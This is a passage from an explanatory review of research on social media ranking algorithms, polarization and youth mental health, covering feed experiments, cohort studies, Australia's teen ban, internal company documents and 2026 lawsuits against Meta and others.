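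The algorithms had no detectable effect on wellbeing. The estimate was −0.003 SD, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to +0.03. This interval rules out a benefit as large as the 0.060 SD that people gained from leaving Facebook for five extra weeks, but a benefit half that size remains possible.

Participants also received less treatment than the description "six months on three platforms" suggests. The extension worked only on computers, where participants spent roughly nine minutes a day on the three sites combined. Because of software delays, two algorithms started in early September and three in October, so participants had received about three or four months of treatment when they answered the final survey in January. Only 3,739 of the 9,386 participants completed that survey, although dropout rates were similar across the groups.

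Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day (about 7%) and time on Reddit fell by 0.2 minutes (11%), but time on X rose by 0.32 minutes (11%). The increase on X is somewhat uncertain, because one of the five algorithms, Diverse Approval, reduced time there by half a minute, and a simple average of the five effects is only 0.13 minutes. Still, all five estimates for polarization were negative, while the effects on use were positive in some cases and negative in others, so time spent would have been a poor measure of which ranking made people less hostile.

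### How many people a small effect requires

Suppose an experiment surveys two groups of n people once each. The standard error, a measure of how far the estimated difference typically strays from the true one by chance, is √(2/n) standard deviations. A result is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For an 80% chance of getting such a result, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in total. Setting the effect d equal to 2.8 × √(2/n) and solving for n gives:

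people per group = 15.7 / d²

The approximation used in earlier sections rounds 15.7 up to 16.

| True effect (SD) | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 0.12 | 1,100 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 0.03 | 17,400 |

Stray and colleagues found an effect of 0.027 SD with far fewer people because they surveyed participants before and after the change. Someone who dislikes the other party in August will probably still dislike it in January, and subtracting the earlier answer removes much of this stable variation. A single survey would need about 14,000 people per group to match their standard error of 0.012 SD. Even so, they could reliably detect only effects of about 0.034 SD or more. For a single algorithm, the limit was about 0.05 SD, so the study can't show which of the five worked best.

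Outside researchers may struggle to do much better. Stray and colleagues contacted more than 250,000 people and spent over $400,000, mostly on recruitment. They believe they came close to exhausting the American market for survey participants for a few weeks.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The people in the Meta experiments had used ranked feeds before the researchers switched them to chronological ones. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) also tested the switch from a chronological feed to a ranked one. The researchers could run the experiment without X's cooperation because, in the summer of 2023, X users could choose between a "For you" tab ranked by the algorithm and a chronological "Following" tab. They paid people $2.50 to use a randomly assigned tab for seven weeks and complete a second survey, which 4,965 people did.

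About 76% of the participants had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one. Gauthier and colleagues compared people who switched with people who had started on the same feed and stayed on it. This gave them two experiments, one on turning the algorithm on and one on turning it off.

| Outcome (effects in SD) | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
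|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news questions combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Low wellbeing | +0.03 | +0.01 |

Switching the algorithm on had statistically significant effects on engagement and on all four measures of political opinion, but switching it off had no significant effect on anything in the table. Of the people who switched to the algorithm, 25.2% thought the Trump investigations were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Those who switched were also 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. The changes seem to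 have been mainly among Republicans and independents, although the sample was too small for a reliable comparison.

To see what the algorithm was promoting, the researchers collected the first 100 posts in both the algorithmic and chronological versions of several hundred participants' feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged about 13,200 likes, compared with 2,800 in the chronological one. News organizations accounted for 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed and 27% in the chronological one, while political activists accounted for 27% and 22%. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one, and liberal posts made up 33% and 32%.

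An extra 2.5 conservative posts per hundred seems a small cause for the change in opinions. The accounts people followed may have mattered more. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became more likely to follow conservative activists, by 0.18 SD. By the end, their chronological tab contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than it would have if they had never switched. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference before the experiment.

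People who switched the algorithm off kept following the accounts they already followed. Gauthier and colleagues conclude that the algorithm has a lasting effect because it introduces people to accounts that stay in their feeds after they switch it off.

### What a switch-off experiment can miss

Suppose a group of users each follow 200 accounts, including 20 activists they discovered through the algorithm and have read for years. Researchers randomly move half of the users to a chronological feed, but both halves still follow the activists. If the activists changed the users' opinions, they did so in both halves, so the experiment does not detect the change. It measures only the effect of several more weeks of ranking, and provides little evidence about what the users would think if the algorithm had never existed.

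The null results from Meta's chronological feeds are open to this objection. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that it may also explain why the 2018 deactivation experiment reduced political polarization when the chronological feeds did not, since quitting Facebook removes the followed accounts as well as the ranking. Milli and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their Twitter audit. Their chronological feeds came from accounts that the algorithm had helped people find, so the comparison probably understates the algorithm's total effect.

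The X experiment shows that a test that switches the algorithm off can miss its lasting effects, but it doesn't show that Meta's ranking changed anyone's opinions. The explanation for the lasting effect requires a feed that introduces people to new political accounts, and a feed made up mostly of friends' posts would do this less. Gauthier and colleagues also didn't switch the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They inferred the lasting effect by combining results from two different groups.

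People who had started on the chronological feed had chosen it over the default, and they were older, more educated and more likely to use X for news than people who had started on the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for such differences and still found an effect in only one direction, but differences they didn't measure could explain this. For example, someone who cares enough to change the setting might also react more strongly to an unfamiliar feed. And because the algorithmic feed was the default, many of the people who chose the chronological feed had probably used the algorithmic one before, so the experiment may not show how the algorithm affects someone who is new to X.

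The chronological starters were also a small group, with 1,206 people divided between the two feeds. By the formula above, a single survey of that many people can reliably detect only effects of about 0.16 SD or larger. Adjusting for earlier answers and other characteristics lowered this minimum to about 0.12 SD, almost exactly the effect the researchers found. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.04 to 0.21 SD, so the true effect could be a third as large as the estimate. The evidence on followed accounts comes from only 556 of the chronological starters.

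Switching the algorithmic feed off had no detectable effect, and sample size doesn't explain this, because the group that started on that feed had 3,759 people. A full reversal of the effect of switching it on would have moved their combined score 0.12 SD in the liberal direction. The published figures imply a 95% confidence interval from about 0.03 SD in the liberal direction to 0.06 SD in the conservative direction, which excludes a full reversal.

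The direction of the effect may be specific to X in 2023. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Walter Quattrociocchi, a data scientist at Sapienza University of Rome, argues that the algorithm promoted highly engaging political posts, which happened to be more conservative in that setting. Gauthier and colleagues note that an owner's preferences can also influence a platform's ranking. Their experiment tested X's whole algorithm, so it can't separate the effect of predicting engagement from that of other choices in the formula.

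Seven weeks may also be too short for some outcomes to change. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that political identities may take much longer to shift than opinions about current issues. The experiment cannot show whether the change in opinions would have kept growing or faded after that.

The switch-off results help estimate how much of the benefit of leaving Facebook comes from escaping its ranking, which the deactivation experiments left open. Moving to a chronological feed on X had no clear effect on wellbeing, and the confidence interval makes an improvement of more than about 0.03 SD unlikely. If the two platforms and the survey questions are comparable, escaping the ranking accounts for at most about half of the 0.060 SD benefit of leaving Facebook. As with the deactivation experiments, though, a few weeks may be too short to undo a slow harm.

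### Small effects across a population

An effect of 0.03 SD would be too small to notice in any one person. On a bell-shaped distribution, it moves someone from the middle to the 51st percentile. For a whole population, it can be more useful to count the people near an extreme. Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, estimates that at least 54 million American adults use X. Suppose 10% of them are hostile enough toward the other party to refuse to work with its supporters. If everyone's hostility fell by 0.03 SD, the share would drop to about 9.5%, which is roughly 280,000 fewer people.

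This calculation assumes that a result from volunteers on three websites applies to everyone on X and that all of them change by the same amount. If the improvement was mostly among people who were never very hostile, the number of extremely hostile people might not change at all. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for political violence or on empathy for the other side. A fall in hostility would matter more in practice if these had improved too.

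They also compare their result with the long-term trend. The gap on the feeling thermometer has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year in the United States, so a reduction of 1.5 degrees cancels two and a half years of growth, though the gap would return in the same amount of time if the trend continued. Other ways of reducing polarization, such as showing people a video or arranging a conversation, narrow the gap by an average of 5.4 degrees, but the effect wears off and someone has to reach each person individually. A platform can apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running.

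The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* argues that a platform would get larger effects than the experiment did, because it could change the feeds on people's phones, where most social media use takes place. Users who became less hostile might also share fewer hostile posts with their friends, and politicians and journalists might change what they write if calmer posts ranked higher. These predictions are reasonable, but the experiment tested none of them. The paper also calls the effects of an algorithmic change permanent, although the organizers did not survey people after the new rankings ended.

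Because these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of each platform's users, they hardly affected what everyone else posted. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) instead models a chronological feed across a whole network. In the model, the chronological feed consistently made the debate less segregated, but the effect was visible only at the network level. If real platforms behave like this model, experiments on individual users could find no effect on polarization even when the ranking divides the public as a whole.

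## Studies that follow people over years

Experiments by outside researchers have lasted months at most and changed the feeds of scattered individuals. To look for slower effects, and effects on whole groups of friends, researchers have to study changes they did not control or follow the same people as they grow up.

### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other colleges in batches before opening to the general public in September 2006. Students needed a college email address to join, and about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin (2022), in *Social Media and Mental Health*, matched the dates Facebook arrived at 775 colleges with a national student health survey that collected more than 430,000 responses between 2000 and 2008.

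Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares changes instead of levels. Suppose the share of students with severe depression rises from 12% to 17% at a college that gets Facebook, and from 10% to 12% at one that is still waiting. The method subtracts the second college's 2-point rise from the first's 5-point rise and attributes the remaining 3 points to Facebook. Lasting differences between the colleges cancel out, and so does anything that affects both equally, such as a recession. The result is right only if both colleges would have changed by the same number of points without Facebook. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption.

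Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health among students by 0.085 standard deviations. Braghieri and colleagues estimate that this is equivalent to raising the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, and is about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. The harm grew with exposure over as many as five semesters, so a test lasting a few weeks would have measured only part of it. The estimate also includes students who never joined but whose friends did, a group that deactivation experiments leave out.

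The effect was larger among students who lived off campus or had credit card debt. After Facebook arrived, students also thought their classmates drank more, although the amount students reported drinking changed much less. The researchers conclude that the site did harm mainly by leading people to compare themselves unfavorably with others.

The weakest part of the study is the comparison between colleges. In *thefacebook and mental health trends* (2023), Dean Eckles, a researcher who previously worked for Facebook and Twitter, points out that the site started at elite universities and reached many community colleges last. Students at the first group of colleges already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect of Facebook. The method assumes that mental health would have changed by the same amount at all the colleges without Facebook, which is harder to believe when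 they started from different levels. If a national stress raised depression by half everywhere, it would go from 20% to 30% at a college with Facebook and from 10% to 15% at one without it, and researchers using this method would wrongly attribute the extra 5 points to Facebook.

Without the first group of colleges, the estimate falls to 0.059 SD and is no longer statistically significant. Braghieri and colleagues replied that excluding these colleges could understate the effect, because their students were at higher risk and had used the site longest. They had also compared students at the same college, in the same semester, who had been able to use the site for different lengths of time. This avoids comparing colleges as different as Harvard and a community college, and the results also pointed to harm. The finding is credible but less secure than one from a randomized experiment of the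 same size.

For the question of ranking, the timing of Facebook's spread to colleges matters more than the exact size of the estimated effect. Eckles notes that the early site had profiles and lists of friends but no feed. Facebook launched its News Feed in September 2006, when nearly all the colleges already had access. Some survey responses are from later, but the comparisons between colleges with and without Facebook come from before the feed existed. If the estimate is even roughly right, a social network can harm students' mental health without software that predicts what they will click.

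Ranking may still have added to the harm. Braghieri and colleagues suggest that a ranked feed and smartphones could have made the site more engaging and its effects worse. They also say the effects could have weakened because people now compare themselves with a much wider group than their classmates. They can't tell from their data which influence was stronger.

### Teenagers' use and later symptoms

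Teenagers may turn to social media because they feel low, a problem known as reverse causation. Cohort studies help by measuring use first and symptoms later. That order alone doesn't rule out reverse causation, because a teenager who was already unhappy at the first survey will often still be unhappy at the second.

One remedy is to compare teenagers whose earlier mental health was similar. *The Effects of Social Media on Adolescent Mental Health* (Vijayakumar, Dashti and colleagues, 2026) used annual surveys of 1,195 young people in Melbourne from 2012 to 2022, and adjusted for the previous year's depression, anxiety, bullying, sleep and parental support, among other things. *Social networking site use, depressive and anxiety symptoms in adolescents* (Shen, Girela-Serrano and colleagues, 2026) followed about 2,350 London pupils for two years and adjusted for emotional and friendship problems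 at the start.

Other studies compare each child with themselves. *Social Media Use and Depressive Symptoms During Early Adolescence* (Nagata, Otmar and colleagues, 2025) and *How do social media use, gaming frequency, and internalizing symptoms predict each other* (Cheng, Panayiotou and colleagues, 2025) use a model that sets aside each child's usual level of use and symptoms. The model estimates whether a year of unusually heavy use for that child tends to precede a year of unusually bad symptoms, and whether unusually bad symptoms tend to precede heavier use.

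Comparing twins offers another check, because identical twins share their genes and usually their home. *Recreational Screen Use and Internalizing Problems from Preadolescence to Young Adulthood* (Gong, Frans and colleagues, 2025) compared Swedish twins who spent different amounts of time on screens. The study counted gaming, chatting and browsing together, so its results are not specific to social media.

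| Study | Participants | Comparison | Depressive symptoms later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagata and colleagues | 11,876 American children, aged 9–10 at the start | 1 SD more use than usual for that child | 0.07 and 0.09 SD higher a year later, in the last two of three intervals |
| Cheng and colleagues | 25,629 pupils in Greater Manchester, aged about 12 at the start | Same | No detectable change in depression and anxiety combined |
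| Vijayakumar and colleagues | 1,195 people in Melbourne, aged 12–18 | Over 2 hours a day against under 1 | 6.3 more people per 100 with high symptoms a year later |
| Shen and colleagues | About 2,350 London pupils, aged 11–12 at the start | Over 3 hours a day against 30 minutes or less | 1.7 times the odds of clinically significant symptoms two years later |
| Gong and colleagues | 21,797 Swedish twins, surveyed between 9 and 24 | Over 6 hours a day of interactive screen use at 18 against 2 or less | 0.29–0.35 SD higher at 24, or 0.19 SD higher within twin pairs |

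The American and Manchester studies used the same model but reached different results. Nagata and colleagues found that heavier use preceded more symptoms, while symptoms did not predict later use. Cheng and colleagues found no link in either direction, even when they separated chatting and posting from passive scrolling. Their sample was large enough that chance does not easily explain the difference. By a rough conversion of their figures, the confidence intervals exclude effects as large as those in the American study.

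Differences between the studies may account for some of this. The American children were younger, and their average use rose from 7 minutes a day to 73 over the study, so many were just starting. Most Manchester pupils were established users. The later American surveys also extended into the pandemic, and parents rated the American children's symptoms, while the Manchester pupils rated their own. Neither study can show which of these differences mattered.

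In the Melbourne study, about 28 in 100 heavier users had high depressive symptoms a year later, compared with about 22 in 100 lighter users, a difference of 6.3 per 100. The difference was largest for girls aged 12 to 13, at 10.8 per 100, though the 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7 to 18.9. There was no clear overall difference in anxiety or self-harm. About 79% of participants had missed at least one answer over the years, so the researchers estimated many values statistically.

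The London study found a clear association between total daily use and later symptoms only above three hours. Short sleep and trouble falling asleep accounted for between 11% and 33% of the link. This fits the example of the late-night viewer, whose tiredness isn't recorded in the log. But Shen and colleagues measured sleep and social media use in the same survey, so some of the children may have picked up their phones because they couldn't sleep.

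The twin results suggest that family background explains only part of the association. At age 18, heavy interactive screen use was associated with depressive symptoms 0.30 SD higher in the full sample and 0.24 SD higher within pairs of identical twins. Gong and colleagues also found that earlier symptoms predicted more screen time later, so depressive symptoms probably cause some of the screen use. Identical twins can also differ in their friendships, romantic disappointments and experiences of bullying, any of which could affect both screen time and mood.

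### The dispute over youth mental health

The number of Americans aged 18 to 23 who reported a major depressive episode in the past year rose 83% between 2008 and 2018, according to Braghieri and colleagues. Jonathan Haidt and the psychologist Jean Twenge consider social media a major cause of the wider decline in young people's mental health. The psychologists Candice Odgers, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski argue that the evidence suggests small or mixed effects.

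The two camps often cite figures that seem to contradict each other. According to the review *Digital Media Use and Screen Time Exposure Among Youths*, Twenge and Keith Campbell reported in 2018 that American adolescents who spent more than three hours a day on electronic devices were 34% more likely to have a suicide-related outcome than those who spent an hour or less. The review *Connected but at Risk* cites analyses of several large datasets in which digital technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in adolescent wellbeing, and calls such associations trivially small.

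But an association that explains little of the variation can still mean a noticeable difference in risk. An explained share of 0.4% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. If half of all teenagers are heavy users and half are light users, the two groups then differ by about 0.13 standard deviations. Assuming a bell-shaped distribution, if 15% of the light users are depressed, about 18% of the heavy users are too, which is a fifth more cases.

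This is a good reply for Haidt and Twenge, who can add that the averages combine television with Instagram and boys with girls. Their strongest argument is that social media can harm whole groups. If teenagers stop meeting in person because everyone is online, those without accounts are harmed too, and comparing heavy and light users at the same school won't show this. The college study is useful here because it compares whole communities. Short trials of cutting back, such as those in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, provide some evidence of a direct effect on users.

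Skeptics can reply that the 34% figure compares different teenagers at one moment, so it also reflects other differences between heavy users and their peers. Better-controlled studies tend to find smaller effects, and the Manchester study found none. Eckles, who finds it plausible that social media affects mental health, criticizes the common practice of marking a technology's arrival on graphs of national trends, since many other things change in the same few years.

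The skeptics' strongest argument concerns the size of the rise in depression. If 8% of young adults had depression at the start, an 83% increase would bring this to 14.6%, which requires the whole distribution to shift by about 0.35 SD. The college study's effect of 0.085 SD is about a quarter of that. Braghieri and colleagues also used a different method to estimate that Facebook could explain 24% of the increase in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. They assumed that its effect stayed constant and did not accumulate, although their results suggest that it grew with exposure. A harm of this size would still leave most of the increase to other causes.

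Some of the disagreement is about labels. Nagata and colleagues call their effects of 0.07 and 0.09 "medium" because they are typical of what psychologists find with this kind of model. Cheng and colleagues cite the same benchmarks but treat anything below 0.10 as probably not meaningful. By that standard, they would have dismissed the American result too.

The camps also disagree less about age than the public argument suggests. Vijayakumar and colleagues cite a British study, which Orben and Przybylski helped write, that linked social media use to lower life satisfaction among girls aged 11 to 13 and boys aged 14 to 15. Together, the cohort studies make a small average harm more likely than none, and harm is most plausible in early adolescence and with very heavy use. They give much less support to the claim that social media caused most of the rise in depression.

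### Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s

On December 10, 2025, Australia began requiring platforms to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law initially covered ten services, including Facebook, Instagram, Snapchat, TikTok, X and YouTube, according to *Legislation on young people's social media use requires evidence-based decisions* (2026). Companies that fail to comply risk fines of up to A$54.6 million, as Nowak (2026) reports in *What can we learn from Australia's social media ban for teens?*

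Bilston, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents*, surveyed 365 young people in the six weeks before the ban. Of those who used social media, only 25% planned to stop completely, while 34% planned to continue without an account and 35% planned to find a way to keep using an account. The rest were about to turn 16.

Researchers led by the University of Newcastle in Australia surveyed 408 adolescents before the country's social media ban for under-16s and again three months after it began. More than 85% of those under 16 were still using restricted platforms, according to Xinhua's *Australia's social media ban for under-16s shows limited early impact* (2026). About two-thirds had encountered an age check, often one that only asked for their age. Between 15% and 19% reported using a fake account, and between 9% and 29% had used someone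 else's.

Daily use stayed about the same among 12- and 13-year-olds, fell slightly among 14- and 15-year-olds, and rose among those over 16. If use would otherwise have risen in the younger groups too, the ban had a somewhat larger effect than their before-and-after figures show. But each age group had so few participants that these differences could easily be due to chance.

Later reports also describe a limited effect. Holt (2026), in *Australia's social media ban for under-16s has had limited impact so far*, reports that nearly 22% of children were on Pinterest, which was not among the ten services, and that their use of AI chatbots had not changed significantly. A Stanford report on the ban covers only its first three months, according to Geraghty and Goldstein (2026), in *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*

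Weak compliance makes any effect on mental health very hard to detect. If 15% of children stop using the platforms and their wellbeing improves by 0.1 SD, the average improvement across all children is 0.015 SD. By the approximation used for the feed experiments, detecting that with a single survey would take about 71,000 children per group. A study of a few hundred children that found no improvement would be weak evidence about what happens when children stay off social media.

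If enforcement improves, researchers could use the ban to study what happens when a child's friends leave social media too, which deactivation experiments can't test. In *Tracking mental health and cognitive changes following the Australian social media minimum age legislation* (2026), Bilston, Brown and colleagues describe a plan to survey adolescents four times, before and after the ban. But the ban began everywhere in Australia on the same day, so no Australian region can serve as a comparison. Sixteen-year-olds are an imperfect comparison group because they share friends and siblings with 15-year-olds, and the 15-year-olds soon turn 16 themselves.

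Other countries may provide a better comparison. Xinhua lists Britain, France, Spain, Greece, Norway and Türkiye among those advancing similar laws. If their bans start at different times, researchers could repeat the college study's approach, using countries without a ban yet as the comparison group. The same problem of parallel trends would remain, since a country may act early because its teenagers are already getting worse.

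### Separating ranking from everything else

A ban, like quitting, removes everything else on the platform along with the ranking, so even a strictly enforced ban would not isolate the effect of ranking. Children who watch without an account may still get recommendations, though less personal ones.

The cohort studies have the same difficulty, because their participants reported how long they spent on social media, not which posts they saw or how those posts were selected. The London pupils' first survey, answered between late 2014 and mid-2016, gave Facebook, Instagram and Twitter as examples of social media. Instagram and Twitter still had chronological feeds for most of that time. The link between heavy use at 11 and later symptoms therefore doesn't measure the effect of engagement ranking.

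A longer study can detect slower harms, but more of these other changes happen while it runs. During the ten years of the Melbourne surveys, Instagram introduced ranking, short videos spread across the major platforms, and schools closed for the pandemic. Comparing the cohort before and after 2016 would not isolate the effect of Instagram's new feed, because the participants were also four years older and had different phones, apps and friends. The ranking experiments on X, Facebook and Reddit avoided this problem by changing only the feed, but they ended within months.

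A platform could keep randomly chosen users on a chronological feed for years and ask them annually about their sleep, mood and friendships. Twitter's long chronological holdout and Facebook's 2018 wellbeing survey suggest that such an experiment and such surveys are feasible. Comparing these users with users on the usual feed would still miss effects that spread through groups of friends.

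## Company documents and court cases

In late 2019, Meta designed an experiment to test what happens when people stop using its apps, but ended the project after pilot tests. The public learned of this through a lawsuit in which American school districts accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of harming their students. The districts' lawyers obtained internal documents and quoted hundreds of them in *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief meant to persuade a federal judge that the case should go to trial.

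### Project Mercury

In a study they called Project Mercury, Meta's researchers planned to have randomly chosen people stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month while others continued as usual. They would work with the survey firm Nielsen and combine surveys with usage data from the apps and from people's phones. They thought this design was much better than that of outside research.

In the pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then halted the project and said internally that "the existing media narrative around the company" had biased the answers. By this account, people reported feeling better without Facebook because they had heard it was bad for them. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global public policy, asked whether this could explain the whole effect. A staff researcher wrote that the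 study "does show causal impact on social comparison". Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies that had hidden what they knew about cigarettes.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, according to Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025). He also said the districts' allegations relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions".

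Participants' expectations can affect any study of quitting, but researchers can reduce the problem without abandoning the study. In the 2020 election trials, they did so by giving the control group a short break. The districts' brief doesn't give the Mercury pilot's sample size or effect size, so the pilot adds little to the published estimates and is more useful as evidence of what Meta knew.

The slides that report the pilot are from September 2020. That December, Meta answered "No" to two written questions from the U.S. Senate about whether it could determine if increased use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression or with signs of anxiety. The districts call this a lie. The reported result was about Facebook users in general, so the answers may have been narrowly accurate about teenage girls, but they left out experimental evidence on a closely related question.

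### Surveys of compulsive use

Meta also ran large surveys on what it called "problematic use". Its 2019 definition counted people only if they reported both guilt about their use or a lack of control over it, and harm to their sleep, parenting, relationships or productivity, each at least "very often".

| Year | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 20,000 American Facebook users | 3.1% had severe problematic use and 55% had mild |
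| 2019 | 42,000 people in several countries | 12.5% had problematic use |
| 2023 | 4,000 American teenagers | 28% had trouble controlling their use |
| 2023 | 30,000 teenagers and 30,000 adults in 12 countries | About 20% of teenagers had trouble controlling their use of Instagram |

Meta changed the questions and surveyed more countries between the 3.1% and 12.5% estimates, so the rise doesn't mean that the problem quadrupled in a year. The difference shows how much such figures depend on definitions. Meta published the 3.1% figure as an upper bound on problematic use in the United States. According to the school districts' brief, it never published the 12.5% figure.

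These surveys show that a platform can look for delayed harms in its own data, although they can't show that ranking caused the problem. For the 2018 survey, researchers matched people's answers with a month of their activity on Facebook. Meta's research linked problematic use to frequent checking, total time spent and passive use late at night. A late-night session that would count as a success in a launch test could therefore also be a warning sign. Another internal analysis found that 43.3% of teenagers opened Instagram at least once a week between midnight and 4 a.m. Among teenagers whose late-night use was problematic, two-thirds started a session from a notification.

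TikTok had similar evidence. In 2021, its Trust and Safety team wrote that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that it correlated with anxiety and with poorer memory and analytical skills. Other documents place the "habit moment", when use becomes automatic, at about 260 videos in a person's first week. At 20 seconds a video, that takes about an hour and a half. Users who deleted TikTok often gave fear of addiction as a reason.

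Instagram's staff found in 2023 that teenagers whose use interfered with their lives were 2.1 times as likely to delete the app. This finding resembles the "cold turkey" pattern in the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, in which people use a service heavily and then abruptly quit. It suggests that measuring retention over a longer period would detect some compulsive use, but would miss people who feel unable to leave.

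### Decisions about ranking and autoplay

The documents also describe how the companies weighed such problems against engagement. Facebook's switch from newest-first order to ranking led people to spend 40% more time in the app each day, according to an internal document. In the 2020 experiment, a chronological feed reduced time on Facebook by 20%, so people with the ranked feed spent 25% more. The figures come from different periods, but either would make a return to chronological order expensive for Meta. In 2020, Instagram's researchers reported that many teenagers named the lack of a chronological feed as the one thing they would change. A researcher testified that colleagues laughed at a proposal to restore it and said it would lower engagement.

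Meta also optimized its ranking system for sessions, or separate visits to the app. In an internal discussion of research on self-control, a data scientist with a doctorate in neuroscience warned that "driving sessions incentivizes us to make our product more addictive". Another employee wrote that "optimizing for sessions just naturally distributes more harm to teenagers". In Meta's internal figures, bullying, self-harm and violent content was more than twice as prevalent for teenagers as for the average user. Some of that gap could come from what teenagers look for or what their friends post, rather than from ranking.

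Meta limited how much a ranking change could worsen its safety metrics, but the limit was looser for teenagers (0.24%) than for users in general (0.1%). Meta's expert on algorithms agreed it was "intuitively plausible" that the looser limit protected teenagers less than it should. Measurements of a smaller group are noisier, which might explain the difference without justifying it.

A series of posts can cause harm even when no single post does. A screen full of dieting tips, for example, could encourage an eating disorder. Meta's system scored each post separately. The company's expert called this cumulative harm a "serious problem" that content moderation alone could not solve.

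YouTube's staff found that after a video that strongly encouraged social comparison, a viewer had a 45% chance of getting recommendations for two similar videos. Experts advised that three or more in a session was too many. In 2022, the staff presented Project VIBE ("Volume Impacts Well Being"), which was meant to identify such videos and spread them out. The project changed the suggestions for what to watch next, and YouTube extended it to Shorts, its short-video feed, in late 2023. It covered only users who were logged in and had given their age as 13 to 17, although YouTube knew that most teenagers did not meet both conditions.

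Project VIBE shows that a company can change its recommendations to try to prevent a harm that watch time doesn't measure. It is unclear whether the change worked. Jessica DiVento Dzuban, formerly YouTube's global head of mental health, thought a randomized test would probably be unethical because it would expose the comparison group to the suspected risk.

In 2015, YouTube also began playing the next video automatically by default to increase watch time. Autoplay soon accounted for 16% of watch time on desktop computers, and its share doubled at night. In 2021, YouTube turned autoplay off by default for users who had identified themselves as teenagers.

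### The verdicts and rulings of 2026

Section 230, an American law from 1996, generally protects online services from liability for what their users post. The First Amendment also protects some of their choices about what to display. People suing the platforms therefore focus on product design, the lack of warnings and misleading public statements. A deception case depends on what a company knew and told people, so a company's loss in such a case is only weak evidence about what its ranking does to users.

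On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury decided that Meta and YouTube had harmed a child, according to Common Dreams' *'Earthquake for Big Tech'* (2026). The jury held both companies liable for harming the health of the child, now a young woman, by making their services addictive. In June, a judge refused to overturn the verdict, according to MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026). Because the finding covers each service as a whole, it doesn't separate the effect of ranking from that of notifications, autoplay and other features that keep people there.

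In the first of the New Mexico case's two phases, a jury found on March 24 that Meta had knowingly violated the state's Unfair Practices Act by failing to disclose the risks to minors' mental health, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico* (2026). The jury counted 75,000 violations and applied the maximum penalty of $5,000 to each, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico*. The $375 million total therefore doesn't measure how much harm the platforms did. The case also covered Meta's failure to protect children from sexual exploitation, which is largely separate from the delayed effects of a feed.

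The second phase concerned public nuisance, a legal claim about harm to the community as a whole. On August 6, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and compared their effects on children to factory pollution. According to SCC Online, he concluded that social media had contributed substantially to the state's youth mental health crisis. He also found that Meta had deliberately designed features to maximize engagement. Experts had testified that algorithmic recommendations, autoplay, infinite scroll and notifications did this.

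No jury has decided the federal case that 29 states brought against Meta. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers limited their claims about unfair design to filters that alter people's appearance, tools for limiting time spent, and Instagram's multiple-account feature, so those claims did not cover ranking. The states also challenged more than a hundred public statements as deceptive, including Instagram head Adam Mosseri's 2021 statement to Congress that he did not believe research suggested that the company's products were addictive.

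In June 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers allowed both sets of claims to go to trial. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) treats the existence and scope of social media addiction as a disputed fact. At summary judgment, a judge decides only whether there is enough evidence for a jury to consider. Gonzalez Rogers made a similar decision about a Kentucky school district's negligence and public nuisance claims against Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap.

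The states' trial began on August 18 and ended eight days later, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories. Bansal and Hendrix (2026), in *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, report that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. The settlement therefore contains no finding about design or deception. It did not resolve the claims by individuals and school districts.

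### What the remedies change

New Mexico had asked for changes to Meta's algorithms. Judge Biedscheid instead ordered time limits, warnings and other safeguards for children (Huamani and Schuettler, 2026, *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*). Meta said it would appeal. The settlement with the other states went slightly further on the feed itself.

| | New Mexico judgment | Multistate settlement |
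|---|---|---|
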